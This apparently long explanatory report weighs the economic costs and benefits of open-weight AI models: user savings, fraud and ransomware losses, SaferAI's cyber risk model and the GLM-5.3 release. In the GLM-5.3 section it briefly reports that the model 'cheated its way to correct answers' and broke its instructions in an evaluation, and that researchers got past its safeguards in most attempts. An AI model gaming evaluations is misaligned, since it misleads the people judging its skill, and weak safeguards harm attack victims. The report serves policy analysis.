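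Models also go out of date faster than software. Blind and colleagues cite an analysis of several open-source projects in which half the code was still in use after 3.33 years. At a steady rate of decay, that means about 81% is still in use after one year. The half-life of code in the Linux operating system was even longer, at more than six years. But another open model overtook DeepSeek's V3.2 after just 57 days. People may keep using an overtaken model for years, but they lose much less if it disappears, because they can switch to a better one for free. It therefore makes some sense to add up the cost of all existing code, since so much of it is still needed, but adding up the training costs of all past open models would mostly count models that few people would pay to replace.

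The software figures also cover all widely used packages or all open-source activity, but a developer deciding whether to release one model needs the value of that model alone. The replacement method gives much smaller numbers for a single project. Nagle, for example, estimates that rebuilding Open edX, a free platform for online courses, would cost about $42 million.

The Apache estimate is probably the most useful precedent, because open models, like web servers, have commercial substitutes with published prices. An analyst can estimate what users of an open model would pay for a closed one, rather than what it would cost them to train their own. But Daffara's objection to the Apache estimate, that some users of a free product would not pay for a substitute at all, also applies to open models.

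## What open models are worth to their users

Nagle and Yue (2025) compared the prices of open and closed models in *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy*. They estimated that open models saved their users between $350 million and $1.23 billion in 2025 (*realized value*), and that users of closed models could have saved about $24.8 billion more that year by switching to open ones (*unrealized value*).

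### Prices and use in 2025

Companies that build software on AI models usually pay by the token, a piece of text about as long as a short word. Nagle and Yue used data from OpenRouter, a service that gives programmers access to more than 500 open and closed models through one account. They recorded how many tokens each model processed and what each seller charged from May to September 2025.

Open models processed about 20% of the tokens but brought in about 4% of the revenue. The average price of a million input tokens, weighted by use, was $0.23 on open models and $1.86 on closed ones. Output tokens cost more, but there are usually far fewer of them.

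Open models are cheap partly because anyone can sell access to them. Sixteen companies ran DeepSeek-V3 and competed on price, while only OpenAI and its partner Microsoft sold GPT-5. Having several sellers does not lower the price if the developer controls it. Five services offered Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, all at the same price.

Open and closed models differed much less in test scores than in price. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the open models in use scored about 90% as high as the closed ones.

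### The savings that users passed up

Nagle and Yue estimated unrealized value by simulating a mass switch to open models. For each week from June to August 2025, they moved all of a closed model's tokens to an open model if one was cheaper and scored higher on a benchmark. For example, Alibaba's open Qwen 235B scored 75% on GPQA, compared with 67% for OpenAI's GPT-4.1, and cost $0.18 per million tokens instead of $2.00.

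When several open models qualified, the simulation selected one by highest score, lowest price or best ratio of score to price. Each rule was tested on four benchmarks. On average, 79% of closed-model tokens had a better and cheaper open substitute.

The simulated switch saved between 57.4% and 80.0% of all spending on OpenRouter, with a median of 70.6%. Nagle and Yue then applied the median to an estimate of what all customers paid for programming access to language models in 2025:

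**$35.1 billion × 70.6% = $24.8 billion a year**

Two other methods of estimating the market's size gave $42.7 billion and $60.4 billion. Across the market estimates, the saving ranges from $20.1 billion (lowest saving, smallest market) to $48.3 billion (highest saving, largest market).

### The savings that users already get

Nagle and Yue also ran the calculation in reverse, removing every open model and moving its users to the cheapest closed model that scored at least as high. Total spending on OpenRouter rose by 1.0% to 3.5%. In a $35.1 billion market, that comes to between $350 million and $1.23 billion a year.

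Open-model users accounted for 4.18% of revenue. Switching to closed models would raise their bills by only 24% to 84%, even though closed models cost about eight times as much on average. The increase is limited because closed developers also sell small, cheap models, such as Google's Gemini Flash Lite. The average closed price mostly reflects larger models, which few open-model users would need as a replacement.

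Cheap closed models also weaken the $24.8 billion estimate. Nagle and Yue acknowledge that some users of expensive closed models could save money by moving to newer, cheaper closed ones. That part of the saving does not depend on open weights, and they do not estimate its size.

### Which figure belongs in a release decision

Realized value is the right starting point for a release decision. The $24.8 billion is savings that users passed up when open models were already available, and releasing one more model does not by itself make them switch. A developer can count new savings if it expects its model to draw users from closed models, but it has to justify that forecast.

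The realized figure covers all open models together, so it is suited to deciding whether to ban open weights entirely. The figure for a single release must be much smaller, because most users could switch to another open model. Open-model users spent about $1.5 billion in the $35.1 billion market. Suppose one model accounts for a tenth of that spending and the next-best open model costs 20% more. The release would then save its users about $29 million a year, or $10 million in total if an equally good and cheap model arrives after four months.

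### How much is a transfer?

A user who moves from a closed model to an open one saves $1.63 per million tokens at average prices. Society gains only if the open model takes less computing power and labor to run. The rest of the saving is a transfer from the closed provider to the user.

Closed providers do not generally publish what their models cost to run, so the table uses three guesses at that cost. It also assumes that the open price of $0.23 equals the cost of running the open model.

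| Cost of running the closed model | Gain to society | Transfer to users |
|---|---|---|
| $0.23 | $0 | $1.63 (100%) |
| $0.60 | $0.37 (23%) | $1.26 (77%) |
| $1.00 | $0.77 (47%) | $0.86 (53%) |

Nagle and Yue attribute the price gap mainly to competition rather than to better technology, which suggests that most of the saving is a transfer. If the running cost were $0.60, only $5.6 billion of the $24.8 billion would be a gain to society.

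Lower prices also let people use models for tasks that were not worth the closed price, and this gain is not a transfer. Suppose a user who switches buys 50% more tokens, and the value of the extra tokens is spread evenly between $0.23 and $1.86 per million. For every million tokens the user bought before, the extra use is then worth $0.41 more than it costs. The simulation omits this gain because it holds use constant.

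Realized value is also partly a transfer from closed providers to users. If open models disappeared, some of the extra money their users paid would become profit for closed providers. That profit would be a loss in an analysis for a country that buys its AI from foreign companies, but not in a global analysis.

### How big was the market?

Both dollar figures depend on the size of the market, and the estimate of $35.1 billion is probably too high. Nagle and Yue extrapolated it from figures by Menlo Ventures (2025), an investor in Anthropic and OpenRouter, which estimated that spending had risen from $3.5 billion to $8.4 billion by the middle of 2025. They treated the $3.5 billion as spending in all of 2024 and the $8.4 billion as spending in the first half of 2025 alone, then fitted an exponential curve, which put the second half at $26.7 billion. A straight line through the same two figures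 gives $21.2 billion for all of 2025, which would reduce the $24.8 billion to $15.0 billion.

But the $8.4 billion was more likely an annual rate. National Law Review's *Enterprise LLM Spend Reaches $8.4B as Anthropic Overtakes OpenAI* describes a rise from $3.5 billion "in November 2024" to $8.4 billion "by mid-2025", wording that fits an annual rate better than a half-year total. Menlo's year-end report, *2025* (Tully, Redfern and colleagues, 2025), put spending for the full year at $12.5 billion. If customers had already spent $8.4 billion by June, they would have spent only $4.1 billion in the rest of the year, about half as much, even though the market was booming.

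The $60.4 billion estimate has a different problem, which is that OpenRouter's customers evidently use OpenAI much less than other companies do. Nagle and Yue estimated the size of the market by comparing OpenAI's revenue on OpenRouter with its total API revenue, which was $2.0 billion to $2.4 billion a year based on their inputs. That would give OpenAI at most 4% of a $60.4 billion market, but Tully and colleagues put its share of enterprise spending at 27%. With a 27% share, the same revenue implies a market of about $7 billion to $9 billion.

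The table applies the percentages from both simulations to each market size.

| Market size, 2025 | Realized value | Unrealized value |
|---|---|---|
| $12.5bn (Menlo, full year) | $125m–$438m | $7.2bn–$10.0bn |
| $35.1bn (exponential curve) | $350m–$1.23bn | $20.1bn–$28.1bn |
| $42.7bn (from Google's tokens) | $427m–$1.49bn | $24.5bn–$34.2bn |
| $60.4bn (from OpenAI's revenue) | $604m–$2.11bn | $34.7bn–$48.3bn |

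The $12.5 billion may be too low for the whole world, because Menlo surveyed only US companies and its total leaves out cloud services that run models for customers. Dubach's *Reconciling Enterprise AI Revenue* found that four widely cited figures for enterprise AI revenue, published in 2025, differ by a factor of 40. Still, $12.5 billion seems a better starting point than $35.1 billion, and using it makes both values about 64% smaller.

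The percentages may not hold for the whole market either, because OpenRouter handles only about 1% of it. Nagle and Yue argue that its customers are unusually willing to try open models, so other companies probably miss even larger savings. Menlo's finding that companies used open models for only 13% of their AI workloads in mid-2025 fits this argument. But companies that already use cheaper models have less to save, and OpenRouter's customers spent unusually heavily on Anthropic's expensive ones. Anthropic's models took about 62% of revenue in one September week, compared with 40% of enterprise spending in Menlo's estimate.

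### Why do people pay more?

The simulation assumes that a model with a higher benchmark score is at least as good for the user, though Nagle and Yue do not claim that this is always true. They describe their estimate as the value that users implicitly place on things other than price and benchmark scores, and they list ten possible reasons users choose closed models. Six are preferences that may be sensible, such as wanting to avoid switching costs or to have a supplier that accepts legal liability. The other four are information problems, such as not knowing that a better model exists.

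How much of the $24.8 billion users could save depends on why they pay extra for closed models. If a law firm pays an extra $10,000 a year for a closed model because it makes fewer mistakes in contracts, switching would probably leave the firm worse off. If the firm pays extra only because nobody there has looked at the alternatives, switching would save it $10,000 a year. Nobody has measured how much of the total each reason explains. If information problems explained 30% of it, users could save $7.4 billion, or $2.6 billion in a $12.5 billion market.

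Benchmarks probably miss some of closed models' advantage in quality. Nagle and Yue tested one benchmark at a time, so an open model could count as a replacement for a closed one by scoring higher on science questions, even if it was worse at the user's actual work. Their coding test, LiveCodeBench, consists of competition problems, but companies mostly need changes to large existing programs. CAISI tested GLM-5.2 and found a far larger gap on a private programming test than on a public one. Interconnects' *What comes next with open models* argues that public benchmarks miss many of closed models' recent gains over open ones.

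The price of a token is also an imperfect measure of the price of a task. If an open model costs one-eighth as much per token but needs four times as many tokens for the same task, the user saves 50%, not 87.5%. The simulation assumes that both models need the same number of tokens.

Menlo's mid-year survey of 150 technical decision-makers also suggests that quality matters more than price. Over the previous year, 66% had upgraded to a newer model from the same provider and only 11% had changed providers. Even when the price of an existing model fell tenfold, most users moved to the best new model instead of saving money with the old one.

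Misunderstandings also play some part. In *AI open models have benefits. So why aren't they more widely used?*, Eastwood reports that, according to Nagle, some companies fear that using an open model will make their private data public. This is wrong, because a company can run the model on its own servers. Nagle also says that the $25 billion does not account for switching costs, which can be substantial.

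Most companies seem to know that open models are cheap. The Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that supports open-source software, surveyed organizations for *The Economic and Workforce Impacts of Open Source AI* (2025), a report Meta commissioned. According to Meta's *New Study Shows Open Source AI Is Catalyst for Economic Growth* (2025), two-thirds of the organizations believed that open-source AI was cheaper to deploy. Nearly half of those gave cost as a reason for choosing it, and smaller businesses adopted it at a higher rate than larger ones.

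Meta also highlights that 89% of organizations using AI used open-source AI "in some form". This is compatible with Menlo's 13% of workloads, because a company with one small open tool counts as a user. These results describe adoption and beliefs about cost, and an analyst can't turn them into a dollar value without knowing how much each organization saved. A later Linux Foundation report by Hermansen and Sandberg (2025), *The Value of Open Source AI for APEC Economies*, includes a figure of $3.8 trillion through 2038 for the adoption of all AI, not only open models.

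Some of the savings also disappear when a company runs the model itself. In a 2026 survey of developers for Mozilla, open models reached production 12 percentage points less often than closed ones. When asked about the challenges of using open models, 27% of respondents named infrastructure or computing costs, 24% named maintenance and 17% named poor performance. These costs explain less of the pattern on OpenRouter, where other companies run the open models and include computing in the price.

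### What the estimates leave out

Nagle and Yue counted only paid, text-based use of standard models through OpenRouter, so their figures miss several benefits and some costs of open models. The table shows how each omission affects the estimates.

| Left out | Figure affected | Direction of the error |
|---|---|---|
| Models that people run on their own machines | Realized | Too low |
| Fine-tuned models, which users have trained further for a task | Realized | Too low |
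| Pressure on closed providers to cut prices | Realized | Too low for users, much less so for society |
| Research that needs access to the weights | Realized | Too low |
| Privacy | Realized | Too low |
| Users who would give up a task rather than pay more | Realized | Too high |
| The cost of switching | Unrealized | Too high |
| Quality that benchmarks miss | Unrealized | Probably too high |

The pressure open models put on closed-model prices could easily be worth more to users than the whole realized estimate. If closed models would cost 5% more without open competitors, their users would pay an extra $1.7 billion a year in a $35.1 billion market. But most of that saving would be a transfer from sellers to users, and Nagle and Yue can't say how much open models lower prices because they have no data from a market without open models.

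Privacy is hard to value from prices because some users have no closed substitute. A hospital that is not allowed to send patient records to an outside company would lose its entire consumer surplus without open models, but in the reverse simulation it would be able to switch to a closed service for slightly more money.

Research and fine-tuning may matter most in the long run. Researchers need access to a model's weights to study its internal workings, and a company can adapt an open model to a language or specialty that closed providers ignore. Nagle and Yue suggest that the value of fine-tuning and of the knowledge that spreads from open models could exceed what they measured, but they don't estimate it. Realized value is therefore probably lower than the total benefit to users, although nobody knows by how much.

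### What changed in 2026

Use of open models has grown quickly since the study. According to Mozilla, eight of the ten models that processed the most tokens on OpenRouter in August 2026 were open, and Chinese companies had built seven of those eight. Tunguz, in *The Thriving Ecosystem of Open Models*, puts the open share of OpenRouter's tokens at 69.1%, up from about 20% in Nagle and Yue's data.

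Vercel's *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls 13.6%* (2026) also reports spending on a similar service, Vercel's AI Gateway. Constellation Research's *Open-Weight Models Are Gaining Ground in Enterprise AI* (2026) gives a more recent token share for the same service.

| Date | Service | Open share of tokens | Open share of spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| May–September 2025 | OpenRouter | 20.7% | 4.2% |
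| April 2026 | Vercel | 11% | under 4% |
| June 2026 | Vercel | 29% | under 4% |
| July 2026 | Vercel | 36% | 8.6% |
| August 22, 2026 | Vercel | 62% | not given |

Vercel's monthly shares count only four Chinese developers, so they leave out open models from companies such as Alibaba and Meta. Both services also attract programmers who like to compare models, and neither measures the market as a whole.

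Realized value may not have grown as fast as token use. Total use on Vercel's service rose by 59% in July alone, and some of the new tokens probably went to tasks nobody would have paid a closed provider to do. Valuing those tokens at closed-model prices would repeat the mistake behind the $8.8 trillion software estimate. Spending is a safer basis for an estimate. If open models still saved their users 24% to 84% of what they paid, an 8.6% share of spending would put realized value at 2.1% to 7.2% of the market, about double the 2025 percentages.

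The spending data also suggest that quality, and not just habit or ignorance, had kept users on closed models. Cheap open models took a growing share of tokens for months while their share of spending barely moved. Open models' share of spending then more than doubled in July, almost entirely because of Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and Moonshot's Kimi K3, which cost more than eleven times as much per token as DeepSeek's models. Vercel describes them as the first open models to do a meaningful share of the work that closed models used to do. Even so, Anthropic received 65% of July's spending with 30% of the tokens.

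The savings per token may be shrinking for the most demanding work. In September 2026, Mozilla put the best open model's price at 60% of the leading closed model's, so switching would save 40% if both needed the same number of tokens. In August, DeepSeek raised its output prices to between 2.3 and 4.6 times their previous level. Nobody seems to have repeated Nagle and Yue's calculation with 2026 prices, and their 70.6% estimate is probably out of date.

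### What developers get back

Developers are part of society, so a full tally includes what they gain or lose from openness. *Competing for the Future of AI* (Jamison and Yu, 2026) estimates these gains and losses using 95 open models from Meta, Mistral, DeepSeek, Alibaba's Qwen team and OpenAI. It scores each model's openness from 0 to 1 and counts how many developers built on it each month between July 2023 and October 2025.

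In their model, a company chooses how open to be by weighing the cost of a little more openness, such as helping rivals, against two kinds of return:

**Added cost = φ × (short-run return) + ν × (long-run return)**

The company gets a short-run return from attracting more developers, for example as customers for paid services, and a long-run return from using what it learns from their work to improve its next model. The weights φ and ν measure how much each return is worth to the company.

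Jamison and Yu found that the short-run return covered less than half of the cost of openness, so companies must have expected most of the payoff later. They estimate that when 100 more developers build on a model, its successor scores about 0.05 higher on a quality scale from 0 to 1. More openness attracted more developers to a typical model, but fewer to models with a quality score above about 0.43, perhaps because the best models are expensive to run.

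The split between short-run and long-run returns is fragile. To estimate the cost of openness, Jamison and Yu assumed that φ was 2.5. They then used that cost to estimate φ and got 0.03, about 80 times smaller. Repeating the process with the new value did not produce a stable answer.

The study's results aren't in dollars, so an analyst can't add them to users' savings. Some of a developer's return is a transfer from its competitors, although better future models would benefit society. The weights of all 95 models were already public, and the differences in openness came from licenses, documentation and similar features, so the study can't show what a developer gains or loses by publishing weights instead of keeping them private.

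## Losses from fraud and cyberattacks

Victims reported losing $20.9 billion to internet crime in 2025, according to the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026). Complaints that mentioned AI accounted for $893 million of this. Both figures are gross losses, and there seems to be no official estimate of the share of either caused by open-weight models.

### What victims reported

The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) received just over a million complaints in 2025, and fraud made up about 85% of the reported losses. IC3 did not record mentions of AI in earlier years, so there is no trend in AI-related complaints yet.

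| Type of crime | Reported losses, 2025 | AI-related losses | AI share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment scams | $8,649m | $632m | 7.3% |
| Fake business emails requesting payment | $3,047m | $30m | 1.0% |
| Tech support scams | $2,135m | $19m | 0.9% |
| Romance scams | $929m | $19m | 2.0% |
| Ransomware | $32m | $0 | 0% |
| All internet crime | $20,877m | $893m | 4.3% |

Scammers use chatbots to hold thousands of conversations at once, and fake videos of celebrities to promote bogus investments. The FBI takes the gap between the $632 million and the $8.6 billion as a sign that many victims don't realize AI was involved. This is plausible, because a message written by a model looks much like one written by a person. But the same gap would appear if most scammers did not use AI. The AI label could also include scams in which AI was only the bait, such as a fake AI trading fund.

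An analyst could start the attribution chain from the $893 million. With the invented fractions used earlier (30% of AI fraud uses open models, 25% of that uses this model, and 10% of that would not have happened otherwise), one release accounts for $6.7 million a year in losses. If victims notice only a fifth of AI use, the figure is $33.5 million.

IC3's figure for losses from ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays, is certainly too low. IC3 received 3,611 ransomware complaints, with an average loss of about $9,000. The FBI says the loss figure normally leaves out lost business, wages and repairs, and that some victims report no loss at all.

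### How a projection reaches $40 billion

Consultancies give much larger figures. Deloitte projected in 2024 that generative AI could help push US fraud losses to $40 billion in 2027, from $12.3 billion in 2023. A projection of this kind starts from a recorded loss and compounds an assumed growth rate:

**$12.3 billion × 1.34⁴ ≈ $40 billion**

The result is very sensitive to the growth rate. Losses would reach $30 billion in 2027 at 25% annual growth and $54 billion at 45%.

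So far the projection looks about right. Growth of 34% a year implies losses of $22 billion in 2025, and IC3 recorded $20.9 billion, although its total includes some crimes other than fraud. But this is weak evidence about AI's effect, because losses grew even faster between 2020 and 2022, from $4.2 billion to $10.3 billion, or 57% a year. ChatGPT came out only in the last weeks of that period.

A cost-benefit analysis would also need a projection of fraud losses without AI. If losses would have grown by 25% a year anyway, AI would account for $10 billion of the $40 billion projected for 2027.

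### Is stolen money a loss?

Strict accounting cancels stolen money as a transfer, while the UK government prefers to count the victim's loss. Under either method, the total should also include the costs that a theft creates. For example, a fraudster might spend $6,000 on staff, phones and software to steal $10,000. All figures in the table are invented.

| Cost | Cancelling the transfer | Counting the victim's loss |
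|---|---|---|
| Money stolen | $0 | $10,000 |
| Fraudster's staff and equipment | $6,000 | $0 |
| Victim's time and distress | $2,000 | $2,000 |
| Bank and police time | $500 | $500 |
| Total | $8,500 | $12,500 |

Strict accounting includes the $6,000 because those workers and machines could have produced something useful. If a chatbot replaces most of the staff and cuts the fraudster's spending to $1,000, the total in the middle column falls to $3,500, which counts as a $5,000 gain to society although the victim is no better off. Strict accounting would show AI doing harm only if cheaper fraud more than doubled the number of thefts. These odd results are probably the best reason to count the victim's loss instead.

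The choice matters less in a national analysis, because money that leaves the country is a loss to its residents either way. According to the FBI, organized groups in Southeast Asia run most of the cryptocurrency investment scams that cost Americans $7.2 billion in 2025. The groups force trafficking victims to do the work, a serious harm that figures for stolen money don't include.

Distress can also be far greater than the financial loss. In 2025, IC3 received 11,316 sextortion complaints from people under 20, whom criminals had threatened with the release of sexual images. They reported losses of $1.3 million, or about $115 per complaint. Because these losses understate the harm, an analyst could instead ask what people would pay to avoid such an experience, though a teenager's ability to pay is a poor guide to how much it hurts.

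Fraud also affects people who never lose money to it, because companies pay for filters and training, and people ignore genuine calls from their bank. Small losses of time across a country can add up to more than the money stolen. In a hypothetical example, if 50 million adults each spent an extra ten minutes a month checking whether messages were real, and their time were worth $20 an hour, the lost time would be worth $2 billion a year, more than twice the AI-related losses reported to IC3.

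### Do criminals use open or closed models?

IC3 does not publish which models criminals used, and victims would rarely know. The best public evidence comes from companies that provide closed models, because they can see how customers use them.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. They include a network of fake dating apps that defrauded users, and data thefts by people with suspected links to ShinyHunters, a group that extorts companies. In one of the data thefts, the thieves took a company's access keys for an AI service and used one for about three weeks to attack other organizations.

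These cases show that some criminals use closed models despite the safeguards. That lowers the share of harm attributable to an open release, since a criminal without the open model may be able to use a closed one instead. But closed models are an unreliable substitute, because Anthropic disrupted these operations once it found them.

The cases do not show how criminals divide their work between open and closed models. Anthropic sees only its own service, and it chose the most notable cases rather than typical ones. Evidence about open models is more limited. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* mentions that researchers at the company Dream found open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government. But open-source agent software can run on a closed model, so this case does not establish that the attackers used open weights.

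The 30% open share in the attribution chain is therefore a guess, and 10% or 70% would be as easy to defend. More generally, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* notes that data linking actual damage to AI are scarce, which makes models of that damage hard to check.

### How SaferAI models a cyberattack

SaferAI, a nonprofit that works on AI risk management, has made the most detailed attempt to put AI-assisted cyberattacks in dollars. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, it defines nine scenarios by who attacks, whom they attack and how. They range from an amateur sending fake invoices to a state spying on a government, and include ransomware, data theft and sabotage of power companies. For each scenario, the expected damage is:

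**Yearly damage = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success**

SaferAI works through one scenario in full, in which criminal groups of about ten people use ransomware against companies with 75 to 250 employees. In the baseline, AI gives the attackers no significant help.

| Factor | Best guess | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 10 | 1 to 40 |
| Attempts per group per year | 200 | 75 to 500 |
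| Chance that an attempt succeeds | 6.4% | not given |
| Damage per success | $815,000 | $0.3m to $1.5m for recovery alone |

Rounding the damage to $0.8 million, these figures give $102 million a year.

SaferAI assumes that 700 teams and individuals rent ransomware from the main suppliers, and that 200 of these are ten-person groups. Of those 200, it counts the 40% that attack companies of this size, then the 40% of those that both steal and lock up data, and then the 29% of those that break in through a software flaw, which leaves about ten groups.

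SaferAI estimated 150 attempted attacks a year based on how much work a team can do, 350 based on records of past attacks, and 400 based on how often a group needs a payout to keep going. It settled on 200.

The estimate from past attacks is shaky because some of the records may count a whole group as one "affiliate", a criminal customer of a ransomware supplier. Each affiliate appears to carry out roughly three to six successful attacks a year. SaferAI uses three to four successes per person, or about 35 a year for a ten-person group. The yearly damage would be $280 million with 35 successes per group, but $24 million with three. The baseline implies about 13 successes per group a year.

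An attack has to get through nine stages, from entering the network to locking up the files. SaferAI gives each stage a 50% to 90% chance of success, and multiplying these gives an overall chance of 6.4%. If AI made success at every stage a tenth more likely, from 50% to 55%, for instance, the overall chance would rise to 15%, and damage would more than double even if nothing else changed.

SaferAI assumes that 30% of ransomware victims pay an average ransom of $550,000, which comes to $165,000 per successful attack. Recovery, including lost business and staff time, adds $650,000, for a total of $815,000. Only about 20% of this is a transfer to criminals, so whether stolen money counts as a loss matters much less for ransomware than for fraud. The total is about 90 times the average loss in IC3's ransomware complaints, mainly because IC3 leaves out most recovery costs.

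### What AI adds to the damage

SaferAI estimated the effect of AI using two sets of test tasks, Cybench and BountyBench, that require a model to solve security puzzles or deal with real software flaws. It asked experts to estimate each factor in the formula, assuming attackers had an AI that could complete a particular task. The experts gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay between them.

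SaferAI approached 43 security experts, and nine of them made estimates for the small-company ransomware scenario. They made one round of estimates, discussed their disagreements and then made another. Because each scenario needs dozens of estimates, SaferAI also used a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to simulate five different experts, and used the model's estimates for all nine scenarios. One human expert checked those estimates for implausible values.

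A computer then drew random values from each expert's ranges and multiplied them, repeating this 100,000 times. This process, called Monte Carlo simulation, gives a range of estimates for yearly damage instead of a single figure. The table shows the simulated experts' results for ransomware attacks on small companies.

| | No AI help | Best AI of late 2025 | AI that solves all the test tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
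| Criminal groups | 10 | 12 | 18 |
| Attempts per group per year | 200 | 215 | 250 |
| Chance of success, stages multiplied | 6.4% | 11.0% | 14.1% |
| Damage per success | $0.80m | $0.91m | $0.95m |
| Yearly damage, factors multiplied | $102m | $258m | $590m |
| Most likely yearly damage, simulated | not given | $103m | $196m |
| 5th to 95th percentile, simulated | not given | $8.8m to $1.75bn | $30m to $2.9bn |

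SaferAI calculated the $102 million baseline and the simulated $103 million differently, so the small gap between them doesn't mean that AI adds almost nothing. The baseline multiplies the best guesses for each factor, whereas $103 million is the most common result of the simulation. When several uncertain numbers are multiplied, a low value for any one of them pulls the result down, so the most common result is usually lower than the product of the best guesses.

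Multiplying the best guesses in every column gives a fairer comparison. On this estimate, the AI of late 2025 increases the damage about 2.5 times, or by $156 million a year. However, SaferAI warns that combining most likely values this way is statistically unsound and recommends against using its exact numbers for decisions.

With the AI of late 2025, the top of the simulated range is about 200 times the bottom. The human experts expected much larger increases than the simulated ones, sometimes more than ten times as large. They disagreed most about the number of attackers and the damage, and these disagreements grew as the imagined AI became more capable.

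The AI of late 2025 increased the estimated damage in seven of the nine scenarios, most of all in amateur phishing. It reduced the estimated damage in state espionage and in ransomware attacks on large companies. The simulated experts' rationale was that unreliable tools could slow down or mislead skilled attackers, which may be true. But their estimates also had narrower ranges than the baseline, with fewer extreme values. This lowers the average damage even if the best guess stays the same, so the reductions may partly result from the method.

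An analyst can't treat the nine scenarios as a total for all cybercrime. They cover only narrow parts of it, and SaferAI selected them partly because it expected AI to help the attackers. In the model, every attacker also has unrestricted use of the AI, which is fairly realistic for open weights but overstates the harm from a closed model with effective safeguards. The model leaves out any response by defenders.

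### Finding flaws and fixing them

A model that finds software flaws for criminals can also find them for the people who maintain the software. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro, 2026) divides the defenders' cost into several steps. A model first produces reports of possible flaws. People then check which are real, assess their severity if necessary, prepare fixes, and review and release those fixes. An invented example, in which an hour of skilled work costs $100 and one report in ten is correct, shows how the cost is spread across these steps.

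| Step | Work | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Produce 1,000 reports | $20 of computing each | $20,000 |
| Check every report | 1 hour each | $100,000 |
| Prepare fixes for 100 real flaws | 10 hours each | $100,000 |
| Review and release the fixes | 5 hours each | $50,000 |
| Total | | $270,000 |

Each fix costs $2,700, and running the model accounts for 7% of that. If an open model cut the computing cost to zero, a fix would still cost $2,500. Raising the share of correct reports to 30% would save more, lowering the cost per fix to $1,900.

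Pesoli and colleagues expect the bottleneck to move from finding flaws to fixing them. A large organization can cope with more reports. Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in its Firefox browser in April 2026, and credited Anthropic's Mythos Preview with finding 271 of the bugs fixed in one version. But a volunteer who maintains a small program in the evenings has no extra time to handle ten times as many reports, many of which may be wrong.

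Criminals can study a software fix to learn what flaw it corrects, then attack devices that have not installed it. British agencies cited by SaferAI found that criminals usually have a working attack within a week of a fix's release, while 10% of devices may still lack the fix four months later. If defenders find more flaws, this could therefore lead to some extra attacks in the short run, even if it makes software safer in the long run.

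The value to society of fixing a flaw is the damage it would have caused, which could be millions of dollars or nothing. Market prices are a poor measure of this. Pesoli and colleagues report that in 2024 one broker offered $5 million to $7 million for ways of breaking into an iPhone through flaws that Apple did not know about, but the broker was paying for an exclusive, working attack. Most flaws can't be turned into one. By comparison, Google paid only about $17 million for all the flaw reports that outsiders sent it in 2025.

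Fixing software flaws also blocks only some of the ways into a network. Pesoli and colleagues cite two studies in which attackers exploited such flaws in 20% and 33% of the breaches examined. In the rest, attackers used other routes, such as stolen passwords and phishing, and some attackers would switch to those if flaws became harder to exploit.

### Pricing the release of GLM-5.3

Much of this calculation is still missing for GLM-5.3, a real model that Z.ai announced in August 2026 and trained specifically to find software flaws. According to Axios, it scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known flaws, ahead of Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. It trailed both on a test of turning flaws into working attacks. Z.ai gave selected security partners early access and held back the weights for two weeks to test its safeguards, but acknowledged that it could not control what people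 did with the model after release.

GLM-5.3's safeguards seem weak. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, used simple techniques to get past them in 64% to 100% of simulated attempts. The same techniques did not work on Claude models with safeguards. The researchers work at Anthropic, which competes with GLM-5.3's developer, Z.ai, though CAISI also found GLM-5.3 to be the most capable open-weight model at hacking. Another outside test, by the security company Irregular, had more mixed results. Pogorelec (2026), in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*, reports that the model completed some multistage attacks but broke its instructions in a separate evaluation, so some of its test scores may overstate its skill.

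Fasano and colleagues consider GLM-5.3, like Mythos Preview, strong at building complete attacks on its own. Anthropic gave only trusted defenders access to Mythos Preview and found no malicious hacking with its Mythos models in the cases it investigated. If criminals had no other model of this kind, the release of GLM-5.3 could be responsible for a large share of the harm they do with it. If they mostly use it for things older models could already do, such as writing phishing emails, that share could be very small.

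The benefits are just as hard to attribute to open weights. SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026) reports that, by Z.ai's count, the model found 2,436 flaws in 269 software projects, 1,097 of them of medium to high severity. But Z.ai announced these discoveries before it published the weights, so they did not depend on the model being open. Defenders can also find flaws without open weights. Z.ai offers to scan open-source projects itself, and the defenders with access to Mythos Preview, a closed model, found more than 10,000 flaws.

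The release helps defenders whom a closed service would refuse or who can't send their code to another company. Axios reports that Hugging Face used the previous model, GLM-5.2, to investigate a break-in after closed American models refused its requests. Pesoli and colleagues add that defenders who depend on a few closed providers are exposed to those providers' prices and access rules. Nobody has published a count of the flaws that defenders fixed because of open weights.

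For the months until an equally capable open model appears, the net effect of the release on cyberattacks is roughly:

**Net effect = (extra flaws fixed × chance of exploitation × loss per exploited flaw) − (extra successful attacks × loss per attack) − (extra spending on defense)**

The extra flaws and attacks are those that would not have occurred if GLM-5.3 had been available only as a service. The table fills in the formula with mostly invented values.

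| Quantity | What is known | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Extra flaws that defenders fix in time | No count | 300 |
| Chance that attackers would have exploited each one | Not measured for these flaws | 1% |
| Loss per exploited flaw | Varies enormously | $20m |
| Extra successful attacks | No count | 50 |
| Loss per attack | SaferAI's estimate for small-company ransomware | $815,000 |
| Extra spending on defense | No estimate | $10m |

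With these values, the release prevents $60 million of losses, causes $41 million and adds $10 million of defense spending, for a net gain of about $9 million. If the chance of exploitation is 0.5% instead of 1%, the release produces a net loss of about $21 million. If the chance stays at 1% but the number of extra attacks doubles, the net loss is about $32 million.

Some of these gaps are easier to fill than others. Software maintainers could record which model found each flaw and when they released the fix. Police could check seized computers for open-weight models to get at least a rough idea of how often criminals run them. The number of attacks that would not have happened without GLM-5.3 will probably remain an estimate.

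## Putting a price on sexual abuse imagery

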